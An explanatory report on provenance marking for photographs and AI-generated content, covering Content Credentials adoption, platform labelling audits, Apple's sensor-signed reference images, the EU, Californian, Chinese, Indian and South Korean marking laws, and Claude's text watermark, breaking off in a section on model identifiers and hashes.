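Leica shipped the first camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in 2023 and followed it with the SL3-S in January 2025, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*. Nikon began adding support around the same time as Leica, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024. In 2025 Sony released the PXW-Z300, the first camcorder that signs video. These are mostly expensive models for professionals and enthusiasts, who take a small share of the world's pictures.

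Phones take far more photographs than dedicated cameras, but Google and Samsung use the standard differently. Google built Content Credentials into the camera of its Pixel 10. Samsung's Galaxy S25, from early 2025, attaches a credential only if the owner has edited the picture with AI. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, written in mid-2025, calls Samsung's approach backward. It argues that proving a photograph real is much easier than proving one fake, and that if every genuine photograph carried a record, nobody would need to label the AI ones.

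That argument holds only once nearly all cameras used for genuine photos sign them. Until then, a provenance record on AI content at least helps people recognise AI pictures whose makers did not mean to deceive anyone.

Over the previous year, PetaPixel had asked every camera manufacturer why it was so slow to support the standard fully. Many were waiting to see what others did. Camera makers wanted news publishers to start using credentials, and publishers wanted more cameras that produced them. PetaPixel also spent two weeks testing a browser extension from the software company Digimarc that displays a picture's credentials. It found the extension mostly useless because almost no photographs online had credentials.

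*ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026) reports on a meeting in Tokyo that October about keeping provenance records in television news intact from the lens to the viewer's screen. Broadcasters now receive more still photographs with credentials. For video, Adobe's Premiere editing program supports C2PA, but specialist news-editing programs do not, and a station's archive, video servers and encoders must also preserve the record. 小寺 lists five steps for broadcasters, including requiring C2PA support when they buy equipment, which would amount to a buyer mandate.

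### AI generators

AI companies could start signing more easily than camera makers because their generators usually run on their own servers, where one software change covers every picture. They also had a political reason to sign, because Google, OpenAI and others promised the Biden administration that they would develop ways for users to know when content was AI-generated.

Images from OpenAI carry both Content Credentials and SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed. Google's Gemini also attaches Content Credentials to its images. Meta has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, but in March 2026 Meta's generator did not appear to attach Content Credentials.

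Even a company that signs its output may leave gaps. When OpenAI released its video app Sora in autumn 2025, it added credentials and a visible logo to the videos. The version of Sora for software developers added neither, so products built on it could produce unmarked videos. OpenAI also embedded hidden markers in Sora videos, but only its own staff could use the tool that detects them.

### What the platforms promised

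TikTok began reading Content Credentials in May 2024, when it started labelling uploaded images and videos that other companies' AI tools had marked. In the same announcement, TikTok (2024) promised to attach credentials to its own content within months, so that other platforms could recognise the content after download.

TikTok (2025) reported in November 2025 that it had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated. C2PA (2026) put the total at over 3 billion pieces of content in July 2026, when TikTok moved from general member to steering committee member. The count combines labels from Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and TikTok's own labelling tools for creators, so it does not show how many came from credentials. It also does not show how much AI content went unlabelled.

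In 2024, LinkedIn said it would use the standard to label AI-generated video, and Meta said it would do the same for images. Pinterest followed with images in April 2025. According to the encyclopedia entry *Content Credentials*, YouTube has shown the label "captured with a camera" since 2024 on unedited videos from cameras that support the standard.

### One fake video on eight platforms

In October 2025, journalists at The Washington Post made a clip with Sora and checked that its credential listed OpenAI and marked the video as AI-generated. They then posted it with the default settings to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube showed any notice, and viewers had to open the video's description to see it. The notice labeled the clip "altered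 or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

The Post tested only one clip, which is a small sample. It reported that only TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. X had left the coalition after Elon Musk bought the company, and Snapchat did not appear to have any ties to the standard.

Removing the credential is more serious than failing to show a label. If a platform keeps the credential but shows no label, a journalist can still download the video and check it. After these uploads, nobody could check the platform's copy this way. YouTube had apparently recognised the clip as synthetic before discarding the credential.

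### Two larger audits

Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta ran a much larger test for Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Over three weeks they published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and checked which ones received an AI label. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best with 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, seventeen months after it announced it could recognise other companies' credentials. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

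The companies that responded did not dispute the findings and said that labelling was a work in progress. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, said many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally and show users nothing. If so, the audit understates how many platforms can read the credentials, though viewers gain little from information that platforms don't show them.

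Mantzarlis repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator reports these results:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about one third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Both audits probably overstate how well labels work against deception, because the auditors used well-known generators and did not try to remove the marks, while someone trying to deceive viewers can choose a tool that adds none.

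### Why the labels go missing

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which writes metadata standards for the news industry, attributed much of the March result to differences in where the generators record AI origin and where the platforms look for it.

OpenAI and Google put provenance information in a C2PA manifest. Meta uses the same vocabulary but writes it into an ordinary, unsigned metadata field. Instagram, which Meta owns, seems to check the ordinary field and ignore manifests, while LinkedIn does the reverse. Pinterest checks both, but its software does not interpret Google's records, which are more complex than OpenAI's and follow a different version of the C2PA specification.

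| Platform | OpenAI's content | Google's content | Meta's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Labelled | Labelled | Not labelled |
| Pinterest | Labelled | Not labelled | Labelled |
| Instagram | Not labelled | Not labelled | Some images labelled |

If the audit used equal amounts of content from the three companies, this table explains the two best scores, because LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised content from two of the three and scored 67%. YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's content and did not recognise Meta's, so its score of about half suggests that it also missed roughly half of Google's, even though Google owns it. On the same assumption, 35 of the 105 images on Instagram came from Meta, and Instagram labelled at most 15 of them.

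The grocery industry avoided this problem by choosing one symbol that every scanner could read. C2PA has one standard, but it has changed several times since 2022. As the Pinterest example shows, a generator and a platform can both support it and still be incompatible. IPTC recommends that generators record AI origin in both places. IPTC has an interest in promoting the ordinary field because it defined it, but the advice is sound because writing the same fact twice takes almost no extra work.

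Mismatched formats do not explain everything. Indicator found that results also depended on the upload device, and that Instagram missed many images from its parent company. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said the platforms have the engineers to support C2PA immediately and lack only the will. Platforms have little commercial reason to hurry, since few people choose a social network for the accuracy of its AI labels. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law on AI transparency, told Indicator that the results show companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He already favored legislation, but two audits five months apart give his view considerable support.

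### How many pictures carry a record

Credentials also disappear outside social platforms. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on software that collects images from websites, including news sites, and checks them for manifests. The software ran four times between May and July 2026. In the last run, it found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), and four of those 15 were on IPTC's own site.

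OpenAI had signed six of the 15 manifests, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, though an editing program could have added its record on top of a camera's. Thirteen were valid. In one of the other two, the picture's data had changed after signing. IPTC says this usually happens when a delivery network re-encodes an image so that it loads faster. Cloudflare (2025), which runs such a network, has let its customers preserve credentials since February 2025.

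A Japanese count produced a higher figure from a very different sample. Uravation, an AI training company, offers a free tool that estimates whether a picture came from AI. GameBusiness.jp's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割* (2026) reports what the tool found in 31,734 checks between September 16 and November 1, 2026. Content Credentials were present in 5.8% of them, but the share varied widely with the type of file:

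| File type | Share with Content Credentials |
|---|---|
| PNG | 14.6% |
| JPEG | 1.9% |
| WebP | 0.3% |
| All | 5.8% |

In 87.3% of the checks, the file contained no credential and no other record of AI generation, photography or editing. AI generators often produce PNG files, while websites and platforms commonly convert pictures to JPEG or WebP, so the differences are consistent with conversion destroying the records.

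Users chose which pictures to submit, so the 5.8% does not describe pictures in general. People who suspect a picture is AI-generated are more likely to check it, which would raise the share from generators that sign. Others may have uploaded screenshots, which would lower the share with credentials. The result still shows that a person with a doubtful picture can seldom expect to find a credential in it.

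The count also gives some idea of how well software detects AI generation without the records. In 2,139 checks, the file contained a record of AI generation. Uravation's analysis of the picture's appearance alone scored only 39.9% of these at 70 or above, the level at which the tool rates AI generation as likely, and scored 45.7% below 40. The analysis did better on illustrations, where 57.7% reached 70, than on photographs, where 29.8% did. Some of the files may have been genuine photographs with small AI edits, like those the Galaxy S25 marks, and a low score for them would be reasonable. But the analysis clearly cannot replace a missing record.

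Google has made records easier to check. Its Gemini app has read Content Credentials since May 2026, and Google plans to add the feature to its search engine and Chrome. Other checking tools are narrower. Chen (2026), in *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections*, reports that TikTok introduced one in November that anyone can use, but it covers only content from the apps of TikTok and its owner ByteDance.

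### What a label tells a viewer

According to The Washington Post, Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated was effective at informing people it was fake. Such a study shows how well a label works once people notice it. They are less likely to notice one inside a collapsed description, where YouTube's was.

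Research on websites suggests that viewers may overlook or misread such marks. Chrome users behaved almost the same whether or not the browser showed a company's verified name, and about half of those asked about the padlock wrongly thought it meant a site was safe. Viewers could similarly mistake a Content Credential, which proves who signed a picture, for proof that the scene is real.

A missing label is even harder to interpret, because users should draw very different conclusions from it depending on how thoroughly the platform labels AI-generated posts. Maurice Jakesch, who studies computational social science at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned in Indicator's second audit that incomplete labelling could have unexpected effects on online trust. In a hypothetical feed where 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-generated, a platform as thorough as LinkedIn in the March audit would label 134 of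 them and leave 66 unlabelled, so about 8% of its unlabelled posts would be AI-generated. If the platform labelled only 14% of the AI-generated posts, as Instagram did, about 18% of its unlabelled posts would be AI-generated, close to the 20% among all posts.

Deceptive posts make this worse. Suppose that 50 of the 200 AI posts are meant to deceive and were made with tools that leave no mark. The better platform then labels 134 harmless posts and none of the deceptive ones. The 50 deceptive posts make up 5% of all posts but 5.8% of the unlabelled ones. A viewer who has learned to look for labels may trust an unlabelled post more, even though it is slightly more likely than the average post to be deceptive.

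Labels on AI content also do little to persuade people who doubt a genuine picture. Research on news suggests that people are generally worse at recognising true stories than false ones. Cameras that sign their photographs address that problem directly, and in September 2026 the maker of one of the world's most widely used cameras introduced its own way of signing them.

### Apple signs at the sensor

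On September 9, 2026, Apple announced Apple Reference Image, a mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that photographers must switch on. Apple designed it to address a weakness in the usual approach, in which a camera signs a picture after its software has processed it (Apple, 2026).

A camera sensor typically records only one colour at each point, and software has to estimate the others, correct the lens's shading and adjust the brightness before anyone can view the picture. If the camera signs the processed picture, an attacker can feed false data into the connection between sensor and processor, or take control of the phone's operating system and change the picture before it is signed. If it signs the raw data instead, the signature does not cover the processing needed to make the picture viewable.

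Apple therefore splits the work into two stages. In the first, the phone restarts the sensor in a mode that prevents the sensor's own software from changing the data. The sensor signs the data with a private key that it generated in the factory and never releases. A separate security chip signs details from elsewhere in the phone, such as the zoom setting. Apple calls the result a secure digital negative.

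The second stage happens only if the photographer asks for it. According to Gregory's *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), the phone sends the negative to Private Cloud Compute, a group of servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff cannot see the data they process. The servers check the signatures and confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together. They do the minimum processing needed to produce a viewable picture and sign it with Apple's key. The photographer gets an ordinary photo, which they can edit as usual, and a reference image that shows what the sensor captured. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports that the Photos app displays the two together.

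Apple also establishes a time range for each picture. The phone requests a signed time from Apple every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. It requests another after the photographer takes the picture. If the phone received a time of 2:00 before the picture and 2:11 after it, the picture was taken between the two. A photographer who has no connection from nine in the morning until six in the evening gets a window of at least nine hours, which is accurate but less useful. Apple signs both times together with the sensor data, which should prevent the attack in which the Maryland researchers replaced the timestamp on a C2PA file without detection.

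### Apple's case against C2PA

Apple's three main criticisms of systems that use the C2PA standard are that they sign the picture too late, rely on every program in a chain of edits, and can expose the photographer by tying a picture to a device or person.

The Nikon incident supports the criticism of late signing, since a camera with a working key signed an AI-generated image. But this is a fault in how companies have built C2PA cameras more than in the format, because a manufacturer could put a sensor like Apple's in a camera that writes Content Credentials.

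Apple is also right that a reader cannot tell whether a program earlier in the chain recorded its edits honestly. Its system therefore certifies no edits, which works less well for publishers. A newspaper using Content Credentials can publish a picture that carries a record of any cropping or brightening, but with Apple's system it would have to publish the reference image next to its own version for readers to compare. That would be strong evidence for one disputed photograph but impractical for every picture on a front page.

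Apple's design protects privacy more than most. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so a stranger cannot tell from the signature whether two pictures came from the same phone. The Maryland researchers could still use details in C2PA manifests to link pictures.

Apple chose the requirements that it says no other commercial system meets, and it also wrote the comparison and sells the phones. Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, is a more independent source, although Apple briefed him before the launch and he has helped C2PA study possible harms. He had argued for a similar mode on every camera for more than a decade. He calls Apple's mode the most reliable capture method so far for showing that a photo depicts reality, and praises its separation of trust from identity and its ability to revoke false images.

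### What critics asked

If somebody photographs an AI-generated picture on a good screen, every signature is valid because the sensor did capture the light from the screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection soon after Apple published the design. Apple runs an AI model that examines the raw data for signs that it did not come from a normal sensor. Gregory points out that Apple's paper does not say whether the model also looks for photographs of screens, although specialist verification apps have done so for some time.

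Apple keeps the workings of this model secret because attackers could use them to avoid detection. If pictures from one sensor differ too much from what Apple expects, Apple can revoke every reference image from that sensor. The owner of a faulty camera could lose the proof for genuine pictures because of a score that no outsider can check. Revocation also affects anonymity, because Apple's system needs some way to connect all the pictures from one sensor, even if no outside observer can see the connection. The developers in InfoQ's report noted that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

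### Two systems for proving a photo

On its own phones, Apple avoids much of the problem of two sides waiting for each other because it makes the sensor, runs the servers that develop the picture and writes the app that displays the result, much as Macy's tagged clothes that its own staff would scan. A photographer can show somebody the reference image on an iPhone without any platform's help. The problem returns outside Apple's products. Apple has promised that other companies' viewers will be able to show both versions, but social platforms would also have to preserve the reference image, and most have not managed to preserve manifests.

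Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned that Apple's system would form a silo, because it does not use the standard that Leica, Sony, Nikon, Canon and Google had adopted. A newsroom that receives pictures from a Leica and an iPhone now needs software for two formats and has to decide which signers to trust in each. This is less of a burden than it would have been in groceries, because one checking program can support both formats, whereas a manufacturer could not easily print a different symbol for each chain on one box. Apple does cooperate with other companies when it suits its products. In June 2026 it adopted Google's SynthID watermark for AI-generated photos, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026).

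The greater harm may be to C2PA. In the earlier example with 1,000 pictures, 100 of them deceptive, a missing credential became a useful warning once 90% of the honest pictures had credentials, because more than half of the pictures without them were then deceptive. If instead 30% of honest pictures come from iPhones and never carry Content Credentials, while all the others do, 370 pictures have none, and only 27% of those are deceptive. A checking program that also accepts reference images could restore the warning, but only if iPhone owners use the mode. At launch the mode was optional and worked on two models, so most iPhone photographs carried neither kind of proof.

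## Laws that require marking, 2025 to 2026

Until recently, AI companies marked their output mostly by choice, and platforms decided whether to show the marks. The European Union, China, India, South Korea and California now require companies that offer AI generators to mark their output, but they differ on whether platforms must read, keep or show the marks. In American medicine, legal requirements led to marking far more reliably than to reading of the marks, so the rules for platforms could determine how much these laws achieve.

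### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has applied since August 2, 2026. It places separate duties on providers, which offer an AI system under their own name, and deployers, which use one in their work. Providers must mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems produce, so that software can recognise them as AI-made. Deployers must tell people when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake, a fake that people could mistake for genuine. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

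If a company uses an image generator to put a celebrity in an advertisement, the generator's provider must mark the file in a form software can read, and the company must label the advertisement for viewers. If the company leaves the work to an agency and has no say in how the agency uses AI, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) place the labeling duty on the agency. The law covers foreign companies if people in the Union use the output. It exempts AI tools that only help with standard editing, and it generally does not cover people who use AI privately.

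Social platforms that only pass on other people's AI content have no duty under Article 50. According to the guidelines, such platforms and broadcasters are neither responsible nor liable under the AI Act, though the Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve the marks.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026 to begin marking. Systems launched from August 2 onward had to mark their content from the first day. Companies do not have to mark content that they made available before August 2. A separate ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent also took effect on December 2.

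The same amendment postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by a year or more, partly because technical standards for them were late. The delay for marking was much shorter, and also far shorter than the delays American pharmacies received. The large AI companies already had ways to mark pictures, and several were using them.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the marking rule as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €3 billion. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000.

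National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and those built into the largest platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. It must send a company its preliminary findings before it decides on a fine, so a fine for conduct since August was unlikely before 2027. It must publish its decisions, which will let other companies see how strictly it interprets the law.

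### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires marks that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as is technically feasible, but it does not name a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on June 10, 2026, gives instructions for meeting these requirements. Independent experts drafted it over nine months from September 2025, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, governments and civil society. It has one section for providers and one for deployers, and a company that signs a section must accept all of that section.

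Providers that sign must generally mark content in more than one way, because no single technique meets all four requirements. For pictures, audio and video, they combine digitally signed metadata, such as Content Credentials, with an invisible watermark. The watermark is a backup for when a platform strips the metadata.

The marks must withstand ordinary handling, such as screenshots, and deliberate attempts to remove them. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, explains that providers must also forbid the removal of marks in their terms of use. An advertising agency that deleted a mark would break its agreement with the provider. A platform that strips the mark while shrinking the picture usually has no such agreement, and the Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

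Providers must also supply a tool that detects their marks. It must normally be free, though small firms may charge for it if it is expensive to run. Tools that judge unmarked content by its appearance remain optional because they are not yet accurate enough, which is consistent with Uravation's figures.

The Commission designed an "AI" icon for deployers, in three variants. Signatories must use it or an equivalent label, place it where people will notice it, and use a spoken notice where a visual one is impossible. A shared icon could reduce the kind of confusion the browser padlock caused, because viewers would need to learn only one symbol.

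The Code relies heavily on companies to check their own work. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that there are no agreed common tests for marks yet, so providers will begin with their own. C2PA's certification programme also began by accepting applicants' self-reports. A provider could choose a test that its watermark passes easily, and a regulator would have no accepted benchmark for challenging the result.

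Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use it to demonstrate compliance. But under the July amendment, codes of this kind do not create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that a firm following an approved standard has met the law. An authority can still find that a signatory's marks do not comply.

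A company that does not sign the Code has to prove that its own methods are good enough. It may have to compare them with the Code point by point and can expect more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). The main appeal of signing is therefore less paperwork and uncertainty.

An early draft of the Code would also have required marking from signatories whose AI models other companies build into their products. The final Code only encourages these signatories to mark at the model level, because Article 50 applies to finished systems. A company that builds a product on a model that doesn't mark its output, such as the developer version of Sora, and sells it in Europe under its own name must therefore add the marks itself, even if it is small and has no watermark of its own.

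### Who signed

By November 18, 2026, 266 organisations had signed, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, the German maker of the Flux image generators.

The total number of signatories is a poor guide to how much AI content the Code covers. Local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media, account for 14 of the 219 deployers, while Google's single signature covers Gemini. The absence of a large generator therefore affects coverage much more than the addition of a dozen small firms.

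The list does not include xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, the image generator Midjourney, Apple, Amazon, Adobe or TikTok. Adobe's absence is surprising, because it helped to found C2PA and pays for the Content Authenticity Initiative. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in the same month that the first signatures were due. Companies are not legally required to sign, and some of these already take many of the measures in the Code. But regulators will have to examine each one's methods separately.

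By signing the Code, Meta committed to using signed metadata. In March 2026 its generator still marked images in the ordinary, unsigned field that Instagram seemed to check. The Code binds Meta as the provider of a generator but sets no requirements for Instagram's software. If Meta moved the record into a manifest without changing what Instagram reads, Instagram could recognise even fewer of Meta's own images than before.

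### Claude's watermark

Pictures had carried invisible watermarks for years, but most AI text had carried no mark. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text, and that Claude would attach Content Credentials to files such as PNG and JPEG images. Its text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

A language model normally draws each word at random from likely candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", it might pick "grey" or "overcast". With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the draw (Anthropic, *How Claude's text watermark works*, 2026).

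In a simplified version, the model draws two candidate words as usual, and the key gives each a score of 0 or 1. The higher score wins, with ties broken at random. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 about 75% of the time, because it scores 0 only when both do. The scores depend on the preceding words, so "grey" scores higher in some sentences and "overcast" in others. Over many texts, each word appears about as often as it would have without the watermark.

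Anyone with the key can recompute the scores. Over 100 such choices, watermarked text should have about 75 winning scores, and text written without the key about 50. Such text would reach 75 by chance less than once in a million times. With only ten choices, however, watermarked text averages between 7 and 8 winning scores, and text written without the key gets at least 8 about once in 18 times. Short passages therefore give weak evidence, as do passages with few free choices, such as computer code or lists of facts.

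Some critics objected that watermarking must make writing worse because it influences word choice. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarises a Euractiv report in which two co-chairs of the Code's drafting rejected this. Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield said quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, after discussing it with major providers. Google DeepMind had also watermarked some of the answers Gemini gave to real users and found no significant difference in how users rated them. The co-chairs were defending their own work and Google its own method, but the mechanism supports them, because the model still picks only words that it might have picked anyway.

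The dispute over edited writing is harder to settle. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy, translate or format their own drafts could give them an AI signature. Anthropic replied two days later that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses. A press release in which Claude corrected eight commas and two verbs would probably not test positive. A translation would carry the full watermark, because Claude chooses every word, even though a person wrote the original. The watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, so a newspaper that treated a positive result as proof that no person wrote an article could wrongly accuse an honest translator.

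Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, so a European law has changed the text that users in other countries receive. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka asked why Anthropic does not switch it on only for European users, which should be possible in principle because the method works while the model is writing and needs no retraining. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. Text that Claude writes for a customer in Chicago may also end up on a website in Paris.

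By early December, Anthropic had extended marking to older models. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks. For six of the older ones, the watermark may fail if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. A developer who wanted unmarked text could therefore use one of those models.

Reading the text watermark is much harder than adding it. Anyone can check a file's Content Credential with Anthropic's free tool, but the text detector is still in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations can apply to use it, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Each AI company also has its own key, so a school checking an essay would need access to each company's detector.

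### California's three deadlines

California's AI Transparency Act addresses the makers of generators, the platforms and the makers of cameras separately. The legislature passed it in 2024 as a bill called SB 942. A second bill, AB 853, amended it in October 2025, moving the start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the day on which Article 50 began to apply, and adding the duties for platforms and cameras:

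| Who | What they must do | Start date under AB 853 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of generators with more than a million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in pictures, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool | August 2, 2026 |
| Platforms with more than two million monthly users | Look for provenance records, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove them | January 1, 2027 |
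| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Record the maker, device and time by default, and give users a choice about it | January 1, 2028, for devices first produced for sale from then on |

The hidden mark must contain the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The law does not cover text. From 2027, websites that offer AI generators for download may not knowingly include ones that leave out the required marks, which should make such generators harder to find.

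AB 853 requires platforms to look for records that follow widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. The law does not name Content Credentials, but C2PA's specification is the obvious candidate. Apple's reference images would probably not qualify unless such a body adopted the format. The camera rule also requires a record by default, so Apple's optional mode would probably not satisfy it on an iPhone first produced in 2028.

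If the platform rule had applied in October 2025, it would have covered most of what The Washington Post found when eight platforms discarded the credential on its Sora video. A platform could still argue that it removed a credential unknowingly, or that keeping it was not technically feasible. Neither argument looks strong now that journalists have published tests showing which platforms remove credentials.

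The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court treated a platform's failure to read credentials as one continuing violation, a year of it would cost about $1.8 million, which a company the size of Meta could easily afford. The total could be far higher if the court counted each picture stripped of its credentials. Camera makers have the most time to comply, which is reasonable because a sensor or security chip takes years to design, while a platform can change its software in weeks.

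### China, India and South Korea

China required platforms to act on marks more than a year before California's date. Its labelling measures, which the internet regulator and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on September 1, 2025. Companies that generate content with AI must add visible or audible labels where the content could mislead people. They must also put the company's name and a number for the content in a hidden record in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

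Platforms must check each file for the hidden record and, if they find it, label the post as AI-generated. If the record is missing but the uploader says that AI made the content, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If neither applies but the platform's software finds signs of AI, they label it as suspected AI-generated content. The last two labels help when a record has been stripped, because the check continues without it. The "suspected" label depends on detection software, so some genuine pictures will probably receive it.

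The Chinese rules prohibit anyone from maliciously deleting, altering or forging the labels. A user can ask the company that runs a generator for a file without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The company must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The rules set no fines and rely on penalties in existing laws. A national standard defines the metadata format, which is separate from C2PA's, so a platform that operates both in China and elsewhere may need to read both.

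India changed its rules for online services on February 20, 2026. Services that help people create synthetic content must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed a lasting record of its origin. They must not let anyone remove that record. Social platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical means to check the answers, and label whatever is synthetic. The government dropped a draft requirement that labels cover 10% of a picture. A platform that ignores the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts, which could cost it more than a fixed fine.

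South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users about it and label what it produces, with a clear notice for realistic fakes. In some cases the label can be readable only by machines. Fines can reach 30 million won, about $20,000, but the government said it would not impose them for at least the first year. The duties apply to AI companies, not to platforms that only host other people's pictures.

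### Does the duty reach the platforms?

| Law | Must platforms look for marks or check for AI content? | Must they keep marks? | Must they show a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | No | Encouraged | No |
| California, from 2027 | Yes | Yes, if feasible | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India, large platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No | No | No |

Without such a duty, platforms have a commercial reason to do little. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk quotes from a Politico article, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. A platform that labels AI videos accurately may therefore earn less from them than a competitor that labels them badly. A law that binds all large platforms removes that disadvantage.

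Another European Union law, the Digital Services Act, could fill the gap. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to reduce the serious risks their services create, and it lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. But a platform can choose other measures, and the Act does not require it to read a particular kind of mark. Slaughter and May ask who would be liable if somebody removed a robust mark from a deepfake and spread the video widely. The provider could show that it had marked the file, and the platform could reply that the copy it received had no mark.

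Companies may use what they build for California elsewhere. From January 2027, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok will have to read provenance records in California, and European AI generators will already be adding them. Once the software exists, showing the same label in Paris takes little extra work. But a platform can tell roughly where each viewer is, so it can switch labels off outside California far more easily than Anthropic can predict where a text will be read.

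Platforms that must read marks on pictures may have no duty to read Claude's text watermark. California's law does not cover text, and Anthropic does not include social platforms in its examples of organisations that can apply for its detector.

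## Identifiers and signatures for AI models, 2018 to 2026

The marking laws cover what AI models produce, but the models themselves also circulate. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and change the models. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, hosted about 2.9 million of them in July 2026.

Model provenance is verifiable information about a model file's identity, its publisher and the earlier models it was derived from. A hash can identify the file, and a signature can verify the publisher. Descent is harder to establish, and it matters because few developers train a model from scratch. Most fine-tune a published model (train it further on their own examples), merge several models, or quantise one (store its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on a smaller computer).

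Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these family trees on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Its 18 direct children were five fine-tuned models and 13 quantised copies. The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 steps from parent to child, or about 48,000. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a derived model to pass on its terms, but when the licence of a Gemma descendant changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lack those restrictions. A company that looks only at the descendant's page would not know it might be breaking Google's terms.

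### Names and hashes

Hugging Face names each model after the account that published it, as in ibm-granite/granite-4.1-8b. The account name works like GS1's company prefix, because no two accounts can share one. Other software can refer to the same model by a package URL, which adds the name of the hub and, if needed, the exact version. But such a name identifies a page, and whoever controls the account can change the files on it.

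A hash identifies the file itself, as it does for a photograph with Content Credentials, so it is the same wherever the file came from. But an attacker who replaces a model on a web page can also replace the hash listed beside it.

A hash also cannot show descent, as a toy version with invented figures demonstrates. Suppose a model has only three weights: 0.412, 0.137 and 0.905. The toy hash reads each as a whole number, adds it to the running result, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits:

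412² = 169,744 → 744
(744 + 137)² = 776,161 → 161
(161 + 905)² = 1,136,356 → 356

| Model | Weights | Toy hash |
|---|---|---|
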